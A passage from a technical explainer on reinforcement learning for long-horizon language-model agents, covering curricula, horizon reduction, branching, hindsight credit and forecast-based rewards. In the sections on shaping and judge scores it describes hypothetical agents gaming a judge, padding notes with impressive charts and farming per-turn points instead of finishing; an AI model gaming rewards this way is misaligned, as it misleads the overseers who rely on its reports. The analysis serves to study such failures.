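GORP depends on a repeated sequence of actions leading to the same state each time. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) made the same 155 environments unpredictable by adding a 25% chance at each step that the environment would repeat the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. In more than half of the altered environments, an agent could still get at least 95% of the best possible return by always choosing the action with the highest expected return if all later actions were random.

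SQIRL is a new algorithm designed for these environments. It also explores at random, but it trains a neural network to predict the resulting rewards, so it can estimate the value of situations it has never seen. It then works backwards through up to k steps of look-ahead. The corresponding measure of search depth replaces m with 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap in value between the best action and the next best. When this gap is smaller, the algorithm needs more data to tell the two actions apart.

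PPO solved 96 of the environments, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL succeeded in 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and in none of those where both failed. SQIRL never searched more than five steps ahead before relying on the value of random play. The comparison favours SQIRL somewhat, because the researchers chose the best k and m for each environment but tuned PPO and DQN only slightly. The overlap in solved environments suggests that PPO succeeds in the same kinds of tasks as shallow search, though it doesn't prove that PPO's trained networks work in the same way.

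### Long tasks that need little look-ahead

For a deterministic game, GORP produces a fixed list of up to 200 actions. An agent that plays this list doesn't look ahead, and it would make the same moves if we removed the reward at the end. The list can still be optimal because GORP's search took distant consequences into account during training, when it chose each action for its effect on the total reward.

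The research agent's choice of dataset is similar. If developers try each dataset in enough attempts and let the agent carry on as usual, they can find the better dataset by looking ahead only one decision, even though the outcome comes 1,999 turns later. The policy gradient makes essentially the same comparison, so training could make the agent choose the good dataset every time without teaching it to think about day 14.

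Passing two-week tasks therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent plans more than a few turns ahead. Success is better evidence of planning in tasks like the one with the sure half-point, where the best first action looks worse unless the agent has already worked out what to do next. Even there, the agent may have learned the right sequence as a habit.

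## What happens in experiments when only the horizon grows?

Training can fail when a task takes more actions, even if it requires no new reasoning. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) showed this in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, using tasks that share their rules and differ only in how many actions they require. The failure has several possible causes. A longer task offers fewer successes to learn from, and more decisions that could explain each result. It also gives the agent more chances to make a mistake and more earlier work to keep track of. Other experiments hold some of these causes fixed, which helps to tell them apart.

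### The same puzzle with more moves

The tasks were Sudoku, Rush Hour (a puzzle in which the player slides cars out of the way to free one of them) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). In Sudoku, an agent that fills one cell per turn needs 20 turns for a grid with 20 empty cells and 45 for one with 45, but it can use the same rules of elimination in both. The main model was the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3-1.7B, according to labindex's *horizon length*, a short summary of the study.

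Training was comparatively stable on the two shortest levels. On the next two, with 20 to 30 empty cells, WisPaper's summary *The Hidden Wall* (2026) reports that performance collapsed during training. Kim and colleagues attribute the instability to both exploration and credit assignment. Exploration becomes harder because successes become rare. An agent that fills each cell correctly 95% of the time completes 36% of 20-cell grids but only 10% of 45-cell grids. Credit assignment becomes harder because one wrong cell near the end fails the whole attempt, so training also discourages the correct cells before it.

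The fix was to reduce the number of decisions. With macro actions, the agent can fill several cells in one turn, so a 30-cell grid might take 10 turns instead of 30. This stabilised training and improved results. WisPaper reports that letting the model choose how many cells to fill worked better than using a fixed number. Splitting the puzzle into subgoals, such as completing one 3×3 block, and rewarding each one also helped.

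When the researchers lengthened the horizon again during training, the collapse eventually returned, according to labindex. The length of the action sequence itself seems to have made training unstable. The model had already learned to solve such Sudoku puzzles by then, so it is unlikely that training collapsed because the model lacked that skill.

The repair does not show which effect of length was responsible, because macro actions reduce the number of decisions the model must get right by chance, the number that share credit for the outcome, and the length of the transcript it has to read. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, notes that the number of steps, the amount of text a model can attend to and the persistence of information between steps can all vary independently. In Sudoku played one cell at a time, however, every extra step also lengthens the transcript.

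Models trained with reduced horizons also did better on longer puzzles. After training on grids with 20 to 30 empty cells, a model could solve grids with 45. WisPaper attributes this to greater accuracy on each step. For example, raising the accuracy per cell from 95% to 99% would raise the success rate on a 45-cell grid from 10% to 64%. The skill did not extend to puzzles that require an unfamiliar solving technique.

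### Chains of school mathematics

The paper *h1* lengthens tasks by linking problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. In one chain, a babysitter's pay determines the price of a wallet, and the money still needed for the wallet determines the number of pages in a letter. The model sees all the problems at once, solves them in order, and receives a reward only if the final answer is right.

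The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model called Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct with GRPO. They began with single problems and added one problem to the chain after every 200 training steps, up to five. Such a schedule of increasing difficulty is called a curriculum. For comparison, they spent the same amount of computing on single problems, on chains of five, and on a random mix of all five lengths. The table gives the percentage of test chains each model solved:

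| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Single problems | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Chains of five | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Random mix | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Growing chains | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

Training on chains of five made the model worse at them, while the curriculum nearly tripled its success rate. After the curriculum, the model also solved some chains of lengths it had never trained on, including 3.5% of chains of six, where the original model solved none.

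Errors on single problems explain only part of the difficulty of chains. If the original model's mistakes were independent, its 82.8% accuracy on single problems would give 68.5% on chains of two and 56.7% on chains of three. Its measured accuracy is 35.1% and 20.1%. The researchers infer that long chains need extra skills that the model does not learn from single problems, such as keeping track of intermediate results.

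They also argue that the curriculum taught the model something new. With 128 attempts at each chain of six, seven or eight problems, the curriculum model solved many more chains than the original model, while training on single problems brought almost no gain. But a model that solves a chain once in 1,000 attempts on average has only a 12% chance of solving it within 128. The original model may therefore have been able to solve the chains it missed, but only rarely.

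Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. Accuracy rose from 22.9% to 47.1% on a set of logic puzzles but fell slightly on geometry. On the 2024 AIME, a competition mathematics exam, it rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, a gain of fewer than two problems out of 30.

### Why the required batch grows exponentially

The theorem in *h1* concerns a simplified chain of H steps, all of which must be right. Let q_j be the probability that the agent gets step j right after getting all the earlier ones right. It completes the whole chain with probability

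$$s_H = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_H$$

If every step's success probability q is 0.7, a chain of 20 steps succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts, and a chain of 40 about once in 1.6 million. The signal-to-noise ratio of an update is proportional to the expected number of successes in the batch, so the batch must grow exponentially with H to keep the ratio constant. The improvement from a noiseless update also shrinks exponentially with H, so progress is slow at first however large the batch is.

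A curriculum trains on the first step until the agent almost always gets it right, then on chains of two steps, and so on. To finish with a 50% success rate on 20 steps, the agent has to get each step right 96.6% of the time before moving on. Because it nearly always reaches the newest step, its success depends mainly on that step. Training is noisiest just before the chain is lengthened, when failures are so rare that a small batch might contain none. A batch size proportional to the horizon H is enough to handle this noise. Going from 20 steps to 40 then doubles the batch size, whereas direct training would need a batch 1,250 times as large as before. A reward for each correct step would give the same advantage as the curriculum.

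The proof relies on strong assumptions. Each depth has its own parameters, apart from a block shared by all depths, so practice on short chains cannot teach the skill specific to a longer one. It also assumes that the agent doesn't forget earlier steps and starts with a reasonable chance of getting each new step right. Someone must also supply a task of every intermediate length with a result that a program can check. This is easy for a chain of eight problems, because the last three can simply be removed, but it may be hard to define the first five days of a research project as a task with its own right answer.

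The exponential penalty matters most when success is initially rare. The research agent already succeeds in a quarter of its attempts, so it has plenty of successes to learn from without a curriculum.

The theorem also doesn't explain everything in the table. A fifth of the chains in the random mix were single problems, which should provide a strong signal, and another fifth were pairs. In the simplified model, an agent trained on a mix of five lengths would need about five times as much data to learn each length, but the mixing wouldn't make it worse. The fall from 35.1% to 12.7% on chains of two suggests that training became unstable in some way that the theorem doesn't cover.

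Long chains don't need to make up much of the data. A curriculum moderately skewed toward short examples reached about the same accuracy as one with equal numbers of each length, but it took more compute because the model had to train for longer on the examples it had.

### When does practice on short tasks carry over to long ones?

The Sudoku model handled longer puzzles after training on shorter ones, but the *h1* model gained almost nothing on chains from training on single problems. *R-HORIZON* (2025), which also links mathematics problems into chains, found a similar failure in a stronger model. R1-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes long reasoning before it answers, solved 93.6% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark but only 11.8% of chains of eight such problems, where a chain counts only if every answer is right. GRPO training on single problems raised accuracy on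 single problems to 95.6% and lowered accuracy on the chains to 8.4%. If errors were independent, 95.6% accuracy on single problems would give about 70% on chains of eight.

Training on chains of two raised the success rate on chains of eight to 21.4%, and training on chains of four raised it to 50.6%. So the model still didn't need to practise on full-length chains, but it did need some practice with several problems in a row. Chains of two also raised accuracy on single problems from the 2024 AIME by 7.5 percentage points compared with ordinary training, but chains of four slightly lowered the average on single problems.

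The default reward in these runs depended only on the last answer in the chain. A model trained on chains of two had an average success rate on chains of 36.5% with this reward, and 40.2% when the reward required every answer to be right. Both rewards come at the end, so a final reward can improve training more if it checks more of the work.

The two papers differ on what goes wrong in long chains. *h1* emphasises keeping track of intermediate results. In *R-HORIZON*, relatively few mistakes came from linking one problem to the next, and most of the additional errors in longer chains were within individual problems. Models also often stopped after answering only some of the problems and, when reviewing their work, tended to check only the current one. These may be habits from training on one problem at a time.

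Transfer to longer tasks can fail even when training doesn't rely on a final reward. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model that learned four-step workflows from examples of the correct actions. It completed every four-step task, but only 25% of eight-step tasks and no sixteen-step tasks. On eight-step tasks, its accuracy on each step after the fourth was 68.8% when all the previous actions were correct. At that accuracy, it would get all four remaining steps right 22% of the time, close to the observed 25%. Poor credit assignment can't be the cause, because the training data showed the right action at every step. The longer workflows also contained more accumulated material, so they differed in more than the number of steps.

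The clearest evidence that some long examples are necessary comes from *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026), by Men, Jin and colleagues at the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences. They trained models from scratch on an invented crafting game, so that they knew exactly what the models had seen. The agent has to make a target item by combining materials over several turns, using recipes it learned in training. Short tasks take 1 to 5 steps, middle tasks 6 to 8, and long tasks 9 or more.

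A model trained only on short tasks solved 93% of short test tasks at least once in eight attempts, but only 0.8% of middle-length tasks and no long ones. Adding 5% of the middle-length examples to its training data raised its success on middle-length tasks to 52%. Success on long tasks rose more gradually. A model trained on all the short and middle-length examples solved 2.7% of long tasks. Adding 5% of the long examples raised this to 11.5%, and adding half of them raised it to 78.5%.

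Practice on short tasks may carry over when the longer task only repeats the same kind of step. In Sudoku, the grid shows everything the agent needs, and filling the 40th cell takes the same kind of step as filling the 10th. In the crafting game, a longer task requires the agent to trace a recipe through more layers of ingredients, which a model trained on short tasks has never done. The workflow results show that seeing the full state is not always enough for practice to carry over, since that model could see all of it.

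### Long tasks with a billion steps of recorded data

Learning from recordings removes the exploration problem if the recordings cover what a good agent would do. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated robots that had to arrange eight cubes, solve button puzzles or walk through a giant maze. They gave four standard methods up to a billion recorded steps per environment, about 1,000 times the usual amount.

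None of the methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely with the eight cubes. Several stopped improving with more data while still well below a perfect score. Enlarging the network 35-fold, to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but did not solve the hardest ones. The same methods could solve versions with fewer objects using data recorded the same way, so the data were probably adequate.

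A version with eight cubes is more complicated as well as longer, so Park and colleagues also built a task in which only the length changes. It is a row of 256 to 4,096 positions, each with two possible actions: the correct one moves the agent one position forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Unlike the combination lock in the worst-case theorems, this one came with recordings that covered every position and action evenly, so the agent didn't have to find the solution by luck.

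Researchers compared two versions of DQN, which learns to predict the total reward that will follow each action. The ordinary version adjusts each prediction towards its own prediction for the next step. The other looks 64 steps ahead before relying on a prediction, so information from the end of a 4,096-step row passes through about 64 predictions instead of more than 4,000. The ordinary version's performance fell faster as the row grew longer. Its predictions matched their training targets about as closely as the other version's did, but they were much further from the true values, and the errors grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and slower learning made little difference.

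The experiment therefore isolates one cause, the errors that build up when predictions are trained on other predictions. Similar errors can build up in a PPO critic trained with λ well below 1. GRPO has no critic, so these errors can't explain its failures on long tasks.

A distant goal can also make the best next action hard for a network to represent, even when the data contain it. One of the four methods imitated the recorded actions without using rewards, and it too failed with the eight cubes. A two-level imitator, which chose an intermediate goal and then actions to reach it, had some success. Park and colleagues combined both remedies in a method called SHARSA. A variant of SHARSA was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, although it did not master them.

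### Too few successes or too much noise?

Men and colleagues also used the crafting game to test GRPO directly on tasks of different lengths. They trained three starting models. One had previously been trained only on good working patterns, in which the agent reasons backwards from the target to the materials it already has. For the other two, half and two-thirds of the patterns, respectively, were poor, such as picking materials without a plan.

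They then trained each model further on short, middle or long tasks. GRPO gave a single pass-or-fail reward at the end. The alternative, on-policy distillation, has a stronger "teacher" model judge every token that the student writes. The table shows the change in average success across all three lengths, in percentage points:

| Share of poor patterns | Success before | Method | Trained on short tasks | On middle tasks | On long tasks |
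| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79.3% | GRPO | +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| None | 79.3% | Distillation | −1.7 | −1.4 | −1.1 |
| Half | 26.1% | GRPO | +10.0 | +13.5 | +12.3 |
| Half | 26.1% | Distillation | +16.6 | +15.2 | +15.1 |
| Two-thirds | 15.2% | GRPO | +7.4 | −0.3 | −1.6 |
| Two-thirds | 15.2% | Distillation | +18.4 | +18.9 | +18.6 |

Men and colleagues attribute GRPO's failure in the last group to poor credit assignment, because long attempts mix good and bad actions. Their results fit at least as well with a simpler explanation, that GRPO had too few successes to learn from. If every attempt in a GRPO group fails, every advantage is zero, and the model with two-thirds poor patterns failed all 3,840 attempts at the long test tasks. They also observed that the model's parameters hardly changed early in some of these runs.

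The model with half poor patterns succeeded in about 1% of attempts at long tasks, which was enough for GRPO on long tasks to help it more than GRPO on short tasks did. Men and colleagues also found that GRPO's updates pointed in less consistent directions as tasks grew longer, which is a sign of noise, but the noise did not prevent learning in this group.

The comparison with distillation doesn't isolate credit assignment either. The student learns from the token preferences of a teacher that can already play, which provides far more information than any division of the final reward could. Distillation also makes the student's attempts less varied. In the group with half poor patterns, the model trained on long tasks with GRPO solved 54.7% of test tasks at least once in eight attempts, compared with 46.4% after distillation.

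This game requires planning, and a final reward helped to teach it. In one example, the agent starts from the target, a "star elixir", and works back through two layers of ingredients to two materials it holds. It combines those materials on its first move and makes the elixir on turn 15. GRPO made such patterns more common, but it did not teach the recipes, which the models had to learn from examples. This matches the earlier calculation that a reward can easily strengthen a planning habit the model already shows occasionally, but cannot strengthen one it never shows.

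Writing out the plan also helps. Before any reinforcement learning, models trained to state what each combination would produce had higher average success than models trained to name the next action directly, by 9 percentage points on short tasks and 46 on long ones.

Developers can also help the agent succeed by starting it partway through a task. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Start, How to Move*, replay the beginning of a successful attempt and let the agent finish. On a benchmark of software tools, starting close to the end worked better for models of three sizes. The agent then learns the last steps first, which makes its later practice on early decisions more useful, because a good start leads to success only if the agent can finish the task.

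### From puzzles to frontier training

Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, which struggled at lengths that leading models manage easily. A small model's failure on 30 moves of Sudoku therefore doesn't set a limit for agents like those that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. But the theorem in *h1* depends on the success rate, and a stronger model can have an equally low success rate on a harder task, so the same problem may return at greater lengths.

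Larger models lose less accuracy as chains grow, but the loss can still be large, and it can differ widely between similar sets of problems. In *R-HORIZON*, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 93.7% of single problems from the 2024 AIME and 69.2% of chains of five, close to the 72% expected if errors were independent. On the 2025 exam, its accuracy fell from 92.3% to 29.2%, far below the 67% expected from independent errors.

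Training methods for larger agents also increase episode length during training. *KLong* (2026) first trains an agent on sections of long recorded attempts, then gives it progressively longer time limits during reinforcement learning. *Long-MDR* (2026) raises the number of tool calls allowed as it trains research agents, which eventually take more than 75 turns. It adds guidance from a teacher model in the early stages, because a single score after so many steps is a weak signal for an agent that is still unreliable. Both methods change several things at once, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from increasing the length gradually.

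An early arithmetic mistake usually ruins the rest of a chain, but real projects leave more room to recover from mistakes, so the exponential loss in these experiments probably overstates the effect of adding a day to a project. However, a project may require new kinds of decisions as it goes on, and small models performed poorly when longer tasks required them.

Success on most of these tasks is also weak evidence of foresight. An agent can complete many Sudoku grids by repeatedly finding a cell that allows only one number, and it can solve a chain of word problems one at a time. Adding cells or problems lengthens the episode without requiring the agent to look further ahead. Rush Hour and the crafting game are better tests because a useful first move may show no benefit until many moves later.

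## Which methods carry a late reward back to early decisions?

Because GRPO gives every turn in an attempt the same credit, it needs many attempts to distinguish the useful choice of a good dataset from the useless three-day experiment. Credit assignment methods aim to distinguish them with fewer attempts. Some only remove noise, so the agent still trains for the final outcome. Others replace that outcome with a prediction of it, so the agent learns to do whatever the predictor rewards.

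Zhang's survey of work from January 2024 to July 2026 counts 56 methods for carrying a late reward back to early decisions in language models, plus 13 related techniques. Zhang doesn't rank them, because few papers on agents share a benchmark and only 10 of the 42 that the survey audits in detail used repeated training runs. Researchers tested the methods on episodes of about 5 to 30 turns.

### Paying for progress without changing the goal

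Potential-based reward shaping is an old technique that shows what keeping the objective means. Designers choose a function Φ (phi), called the potential, that scores how promising a situation looks. At every turn they add to the agent's reward

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

With γ at 1, the agent earns any rise in the potential and pays for any fall. Over a whole episode these payments cancel in pairs, which leaves the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. If the designers set the potential to zero once the episode is over, the total reward is

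$$R - \Phi(s_1)$$

Every attempt starts from the same situation, so Φ(s₁) lowers all totals equally and the best policy stays the best.

Suppose Φ is a judge's estimate of the research agent's chance of passing, which starts at 0.45. Picking the good dataset raises Φ to 0.60, so the agent receives 0.15 on day 1 instead of waiting until day 14. The agent then fills its notes with impressive charts, which raises Φ to 0.95 and gives it another 0.35. When the attempt ends, Φ drops to zero and the agent receives −0.95. Its total is 0.55 for a pass and −0.45 for a fail, the same as it would have been without the charts.

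This guarantee covers the total reward, but training also depends on how many later rewards we count for each action. If we count all of them, the rewards from turn t onwards add up to R − Φ(s_t). Shaping is then equivalent to subtracting a baseline, which reduces noise but leaves the verdict as the only source of information about what works. The early reward speeds up learning beyond this noise reduction only if we give later rewards less weight. But then the later deduction that cancels the reward for the charts hardly counts, so training reinforces them.

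Small changes to the scheme also alter the goal. If the designers leave out the final deduction, the agent gets more reward for finishing in a state that the judge rates highly. If they reward the potential itself at every turn instead of the change in it, the agent gets more reward for staying in a promising-looking situation for as long as possible.

### Critics and redistributed returns

A critic is a potential function learned from data. In PPO, using a critic leaves the objective unchanged when λ is 1, but when λ is well below 1, the critic's predictions replace the final outcome as the learning signal for all but the last decisions.

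The forecasts are often poor at comparing actions, the task that matters most for credit. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model solving competition mathematics. They sampled five possible next steps from the same point in a solution and used 256 continuations to measure how often each step led to a correct answer. For most of training, PPO's critic picked the best of the five about as often as chance would. The critics in these experiments still looked well trained by a standard measure of fit, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in results. A critic can probably score well on that measure by recognising which problems are easy, but this doesn't help it choose a step. The *VinePPO* result agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that critics predict the direction of changes in value no better than chance.

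Designers can make forecasting easier by giving the critic information that the agent doesn't have. In SWEET-RL, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, the critic receives the correct answer and the rest of the attempt. The research agent's developers already have the answer to its question, so such a critic could detect on day 3 that the agent is testing the wrong hypothesis. The agent still works without the answer during both training and use.

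RUDDER, a method from 2019, moves the reward itself to earlier steps. As Zhang describes it, a model learns to predict an episode's return from the part completed so far, and each step receives the change it causes in that prediction. Suppose the prediction for the research agent rises from 0.45 to 0.60 when it chooses a dataset, stays there through the three-day experiment, and falls to 0.10 when the agent misreads a result on day 9. The three steps receive 0.15, 0 and −0.50. When these credits are added up, the intermediate predictions cancel, as they do with shaping rewards, so the total preserves the objective if the last value is the actual verdict. The share each step receives still depends on the model's predictions.

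IGPO, a 2025 method, credits each turn with the increase in the logarithm of the estimated chance of success. Using the logarithm instead of the chance itself can change the training goal. Going from 5% to 20% earns almost five times as much credit as going from 45% to 60%, although both add 15 percentage points to the pass rate.

### Measuring instead of forecasting

An algorithm can estimate the value of a situation by continuing from it several times, if the situation can be recreated. Kazemnejad and colleagues do this for written reasoning with a method called VinePPO, where recreating a situation only requires feeding the unfinished text back to the model. The model writes nine continuations from each step of a solution, and the share that reach the right answer is the estimated value of that step. A step's credit is the value after it minus the value before it. VinePPO keeps the objective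 because the average update equals the true policy gradient with any number of continuations, and using more of them only reduces the noise.

The extra writing made each round of training take up to twice as long for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. Even so, VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time PPO took with the larger model and a third with the smaller one. Most steps had little or no effect on the chance of success.

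Measuring every turn of a two-week project this way would take too much computation to be practical. Nine continuations from each of 2,000 turns, with 1,000 turns left on average, come to 18 million turns, the equivalent of 9,000 complete attempts. Methods for agents therefore branch at only a few points. *Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent complete one attempt and finds the turns at which the agent was least certain what to do. It then restores a saved copy of the environment at those turns and lets the agent try again from there. Each branch's advantage is its result minus the average result of its siblings.

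With the same number of samples per group, this comparison is provably less noisy than GRPO's by an amount proportional to the variance of V(s_t), the chance of success at the branching point. The siblings share a past, so earlier events can't cause differences between their results. The reduction is large for late decisions, because by day 13 most attempts are already close to certain success or failure. Just after the choice of dataset, when the chance of passing is 60% or 30%, branching removes only 9% of the variance. At turn 1 it removes none, since all attempts already share that starting point.

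Branching also takes longest for early decisions. A branch from turn 1,900 needs only 100 more turns, while a branch from turn 10 needs another 1,990 and nearly two weeks. So branching helps least with the decisions furthest from the reward. It is more useful in the middle of a project, where separate attempts have diverged and the agent can face the same situation twice only by starting from a saved copy.

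Comparing siblings on day 9 also can't show whether the choice of dataset on day 1 was good, because all the siblings share that dataset. He and colleagues pass some of a branch's advantage back to earlier steps, but the siblings' advantages cancel out on average, so the passed-back advantage carries no information about those steps. Leaving it out still lowered performance by about 2 percentage points in their tests, which the theory doesn't explain.

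In those tests, He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in a simulated shop, in a simulated household and on software repairs. Branching raised final success rates by 5.7 to 5.9 percentage points compared with GRPO. The software episodes lasted at most 25 tool calls, and saving a copy took 1.9 seconds, while an attempt took 182 seconds.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPROUT*, extended branching to coding tasks that can take hundreds of tool calls. They save the agent's conversation and its entire disk after every turn, because a copy of the project folder alone would miss software that the agent has installed elsewhere. Each training group has two attempts from the start and three branches from each. If both original attempts fail, the model reads the failed tests, chooses where to resume and writes the first turn of each new branch. The table gives the percentage of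 tasks a 27-billion-parameter model solved:

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | SPROUT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | 62.7 | 74.5 | 84.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 49.4 | 39.3 | 64.0 |
| DeepSWE | 37.2 | 33.6 | 40.7 |

Training steps also took 39.5% less time than with GRPO, because branches reuse finished work. The reward still comes from the tests, so the goal hasn't changed. But the hints lead the agent into situations it would rarely have reached on its own, and the gains may come more from the additional successes than from more accurate credit assignment.

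Branching can also supply data for a critic. *How Much, Then Where* restores one or two saved points from each attempt and runs four continuations of up to 15 more turns from each point. The critic learns to predict the results of these continuations. Fifteen turns can be enough to finish a short task, but the research agent would rarely reach its verdict in that many.

### What a log cannot reveal

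Zhang proves that the average difference in reward between two branches is an unbiased estimate of an action's effect if the branches start from the same situation and continue under the same conditions. Training must restore the situation, including anything hidden from the agent that influences the result, then run the agent's action in one branch and an alternative in the other. Both branches must continue with the same policy, time limit, verifier and treatment of chance. The estimate applies only to that alternative and that way of continuing.

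Unless the situation is restored, even unlimited logs may not show whether an action helps or harms. Zhang proves this with an abstract example. A version for the research agent could have an old driver on half the servers it works on and a new one on the other half. The agent sees the driver version on a screen that the log doesn't record. It always uses the old library with the old driver and the new library with the new driver, and every attempt passes.

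Two explanations fit this log. The new library may work with both drivers and the old library only with the old driver, in which case always using the new library would raise the pass rate by 50 percentage points compared with always using the old one. Or the old library may work with both drivers and the new one only with the new driver, in which case always using the new library would lower the pass rate by 50 points. No analysis of the log can tell which explanation is right, however many attempts it covers. Running both libraries from the same saved server would quickly show which is right.

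Few two-week real-world tasks allow this. Websites change between visits, online services limit requests, and people give different answers when asked twice. If the research agent emails the owner of a dataset, restoring the agent's computer doesn't unsend the email. Even a contained computer can be hard to restore. Liu and colleagues forbid background processes so that everything that persists between turns is on the disk, but a research agent may leave an experiment running for days.

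Developers can also rebuild a state by repeating all the earlier actions instead of saving a copy. *DeltaBox* (2026), which describes a fast snapshot system, reports that rebuilding one state this way took about 14 seconds in its search tests. Rebuilding day 9 of the research project could take nine days. Developers can avoid some of these problems by simulating the websites, colleagues and experiments, but the agent then learns what works in the simulation, which may not work in reality.

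### Judging decisions in hindsight

Hindsight methods wait for the outcome and then ask which actions it makes more likely to have occurred. In the 100 attempts of the earlier dataset example, the agent used the good dataset 50% of the time. It passed 45 attempts, and 30 of these, or 67%, used the good dataset. Dividing 67% by 50% gives 1.33, and multiplying this by the overall pass rate of 45% gives 60%, which is exactly the pass rate with the good dataset. In general,

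$$Q(s,a) = V(s)\,\frac{P(a \mid s, \text{pass})}{P(a \mid s)}$$

This is Bayes' rule, so with exact probabilities the method leaves the objective unchanged and needs no new attempts. At turn 1, developers can count how often each choice occurs among the attempts that passed. The exact situation at turn 900 may occur only once, so a model has to estimate the probability.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies the idea to language models without training a critic. Zhang explains that a language model reads the completed attempt and generates alternative continuations for its turns. C3, another 2026 method, estimates how the result would have changed if a default action had replaced a given turn. Both methods use the real result of the attempt, but the model only estimates what would have happened otherwise.

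Giving the model the result can make that guess worse. In the dataset example, 15 of the 100 attempts pass with the bad dataset. A model given one of these attempts and told that it passed may produce reasons why the dataset was a good choice. Zhang also objects that an outcome alone doesn't distinguish luck from a real contribution, and recommends checking such estimates against restored branches.

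### Scores from rubrics and judges

Process rewards score intermediate steps. In mathematics, these scores can be measured, as in Math-Shepherd, which labels a step as correct if enough continuations from it reach the right answer. An agent's turns are harder to check, because the value of a search query depends on what the search finds. Developers therefore often ask a language model to judge each turn, sometimes using a rubric with criteria such as "compares the result with a baseline". TARL, which uses such a judge for agents with tools, improved task success by more than 6% over strong alternatives on a benchmark of customer-service tasks.

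Adding these scores to the final reward changes the objective unless later deductions cancel them, as shaping requires. Suppose a judge gives the research agent 0.01 points for every turn that seems useful. Over 2,000 turns the agent can earn 20 points this way, while passing the final check earns 1. The agent would score higher by continuing to run tidy, well-documented experiments than by giving an answer that ends the project early.

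PURE, a 2025 method, is meant to limit this kind of gaming. It values a situation by the lowest score among the remaining steps, whereas standard methods add the scores up. The agent therefore gains nothing by running more tidy experiments, and a hundred good steps can't make up for a serious mistake. But the judge still has to recognise the mistake, so PURE won't catch the bad dataset if it looks reasonable to the judge on day 1.

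Designers sometimes deliberately replace the final outcome as the source of reward. The safety method MONA, for example, rewards each step according to an overseer's forecast of its results, so that the agent has no incentive to carry out long plans the overseer doesn't understand.

### A podcast recommender that can't wait 60 days

Forecasts can work very well when there is plenty of data on how early signals relate to late outcomes. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) studied how Spotify recommends new podcasts. Spotify wants people to form lasting habits, so the outcome is the number of days a person listens to a show in the 60 days after discovering it. By the time this number is known, the show is no longer new. Spotify could instead count who returns on the second day, but that doesn't measure a lasting habit.

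Medical researchers face the same choice when they use cholesterol levels as a stand-in for later heart disease. Such a stand-in is called a surrogate outcome. Instead of letting a single surrogate replace the late outcome, Zhang and colleagues use each day of listening to improve a forecast of it:

1. From older shows with complete 60-day records, they estimate how listening on each day relates to listening on every other day.
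2. For a new show, they start from the average pattern and update their belief every day as people return or stay away.
3. To choose a recommendation, the algorithm draws a random guess for each show from its current belief and picks the show with the highest guess. Uncertain shows therefore still get some chances.

The full 60-day total remains the goal, and real observations gradually replace the forecast. After about ten days the predictions were already fairly accurate.

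In simulations with 200 shows and real listening records, the researchers measured how much listening each algorithm lost compared with always recommending the best show. The algorithm that learned from second-day returns kept losing listening at a steady rate. The one that waited for complete outcomes did about as badly until day 60, then improved. The one with daily forecasts did almost as well as an imaginary algorithm that saw every outcome immediately. But when the researchers removed what the forecasts had learned from older shows, the advantage over waiting disappeared.

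Their theory measures the information in early signals with a number called the value of progressive feedback, V. An upper limit on the expected loss is multiplied by e^(−V). If V is 0, the early signals are worthless and the limit is the same as for waiting for the final outcome, while a V of 0.7 cuts it by about half.

Spotify then compared the two approaches in a two-month experiment involving hundreds of millions of users. The control version waited 60 days before it learned from a listener, and the new version used daily forecasts. Neither version explored on purpose. For recently released shows, each recommendation shown to a user led to over 50% more days of listening in the following 60 days under the new version. Across all shows the gain was 7%, even though slightly fewer recommendations led people to try a show, so an algorithm trained on those first tries would have scored the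 new version as worse.

The research agent's developers would find this hard to copy. Zhang and colleagues had 8.8 million listening records for fitting and testing their forecasts, while a developer might have a few hundred completed two-week projects. Each podcast recommendation is also a single decision, whereas the agent makes 2,000 that depend on each other, and the researchers leave the extension to sequences of decisions for future work. Most importantly, the agent produces the notes and charts that a judge would use to forecast its success, and training rewards it for whatever raises the forecast, while podcast listeners have no such incentive to influence the forecasts.

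### What a forecast is worth

With a good forecast, an effect can be detected in far fewer episodes. The earlier rule of 4/d² episodes is for a pass-or-fail verdict at even odds. For a score with variance σ², the rule is 16σ²/d². Detecting a five-point effect takes 1,600 episodes with the verdict, but only 64 with a judge's forecast on day 3 if that forecast has a standard deviation of 0.1. Each of those 64 episodes also needs to run for only three days.

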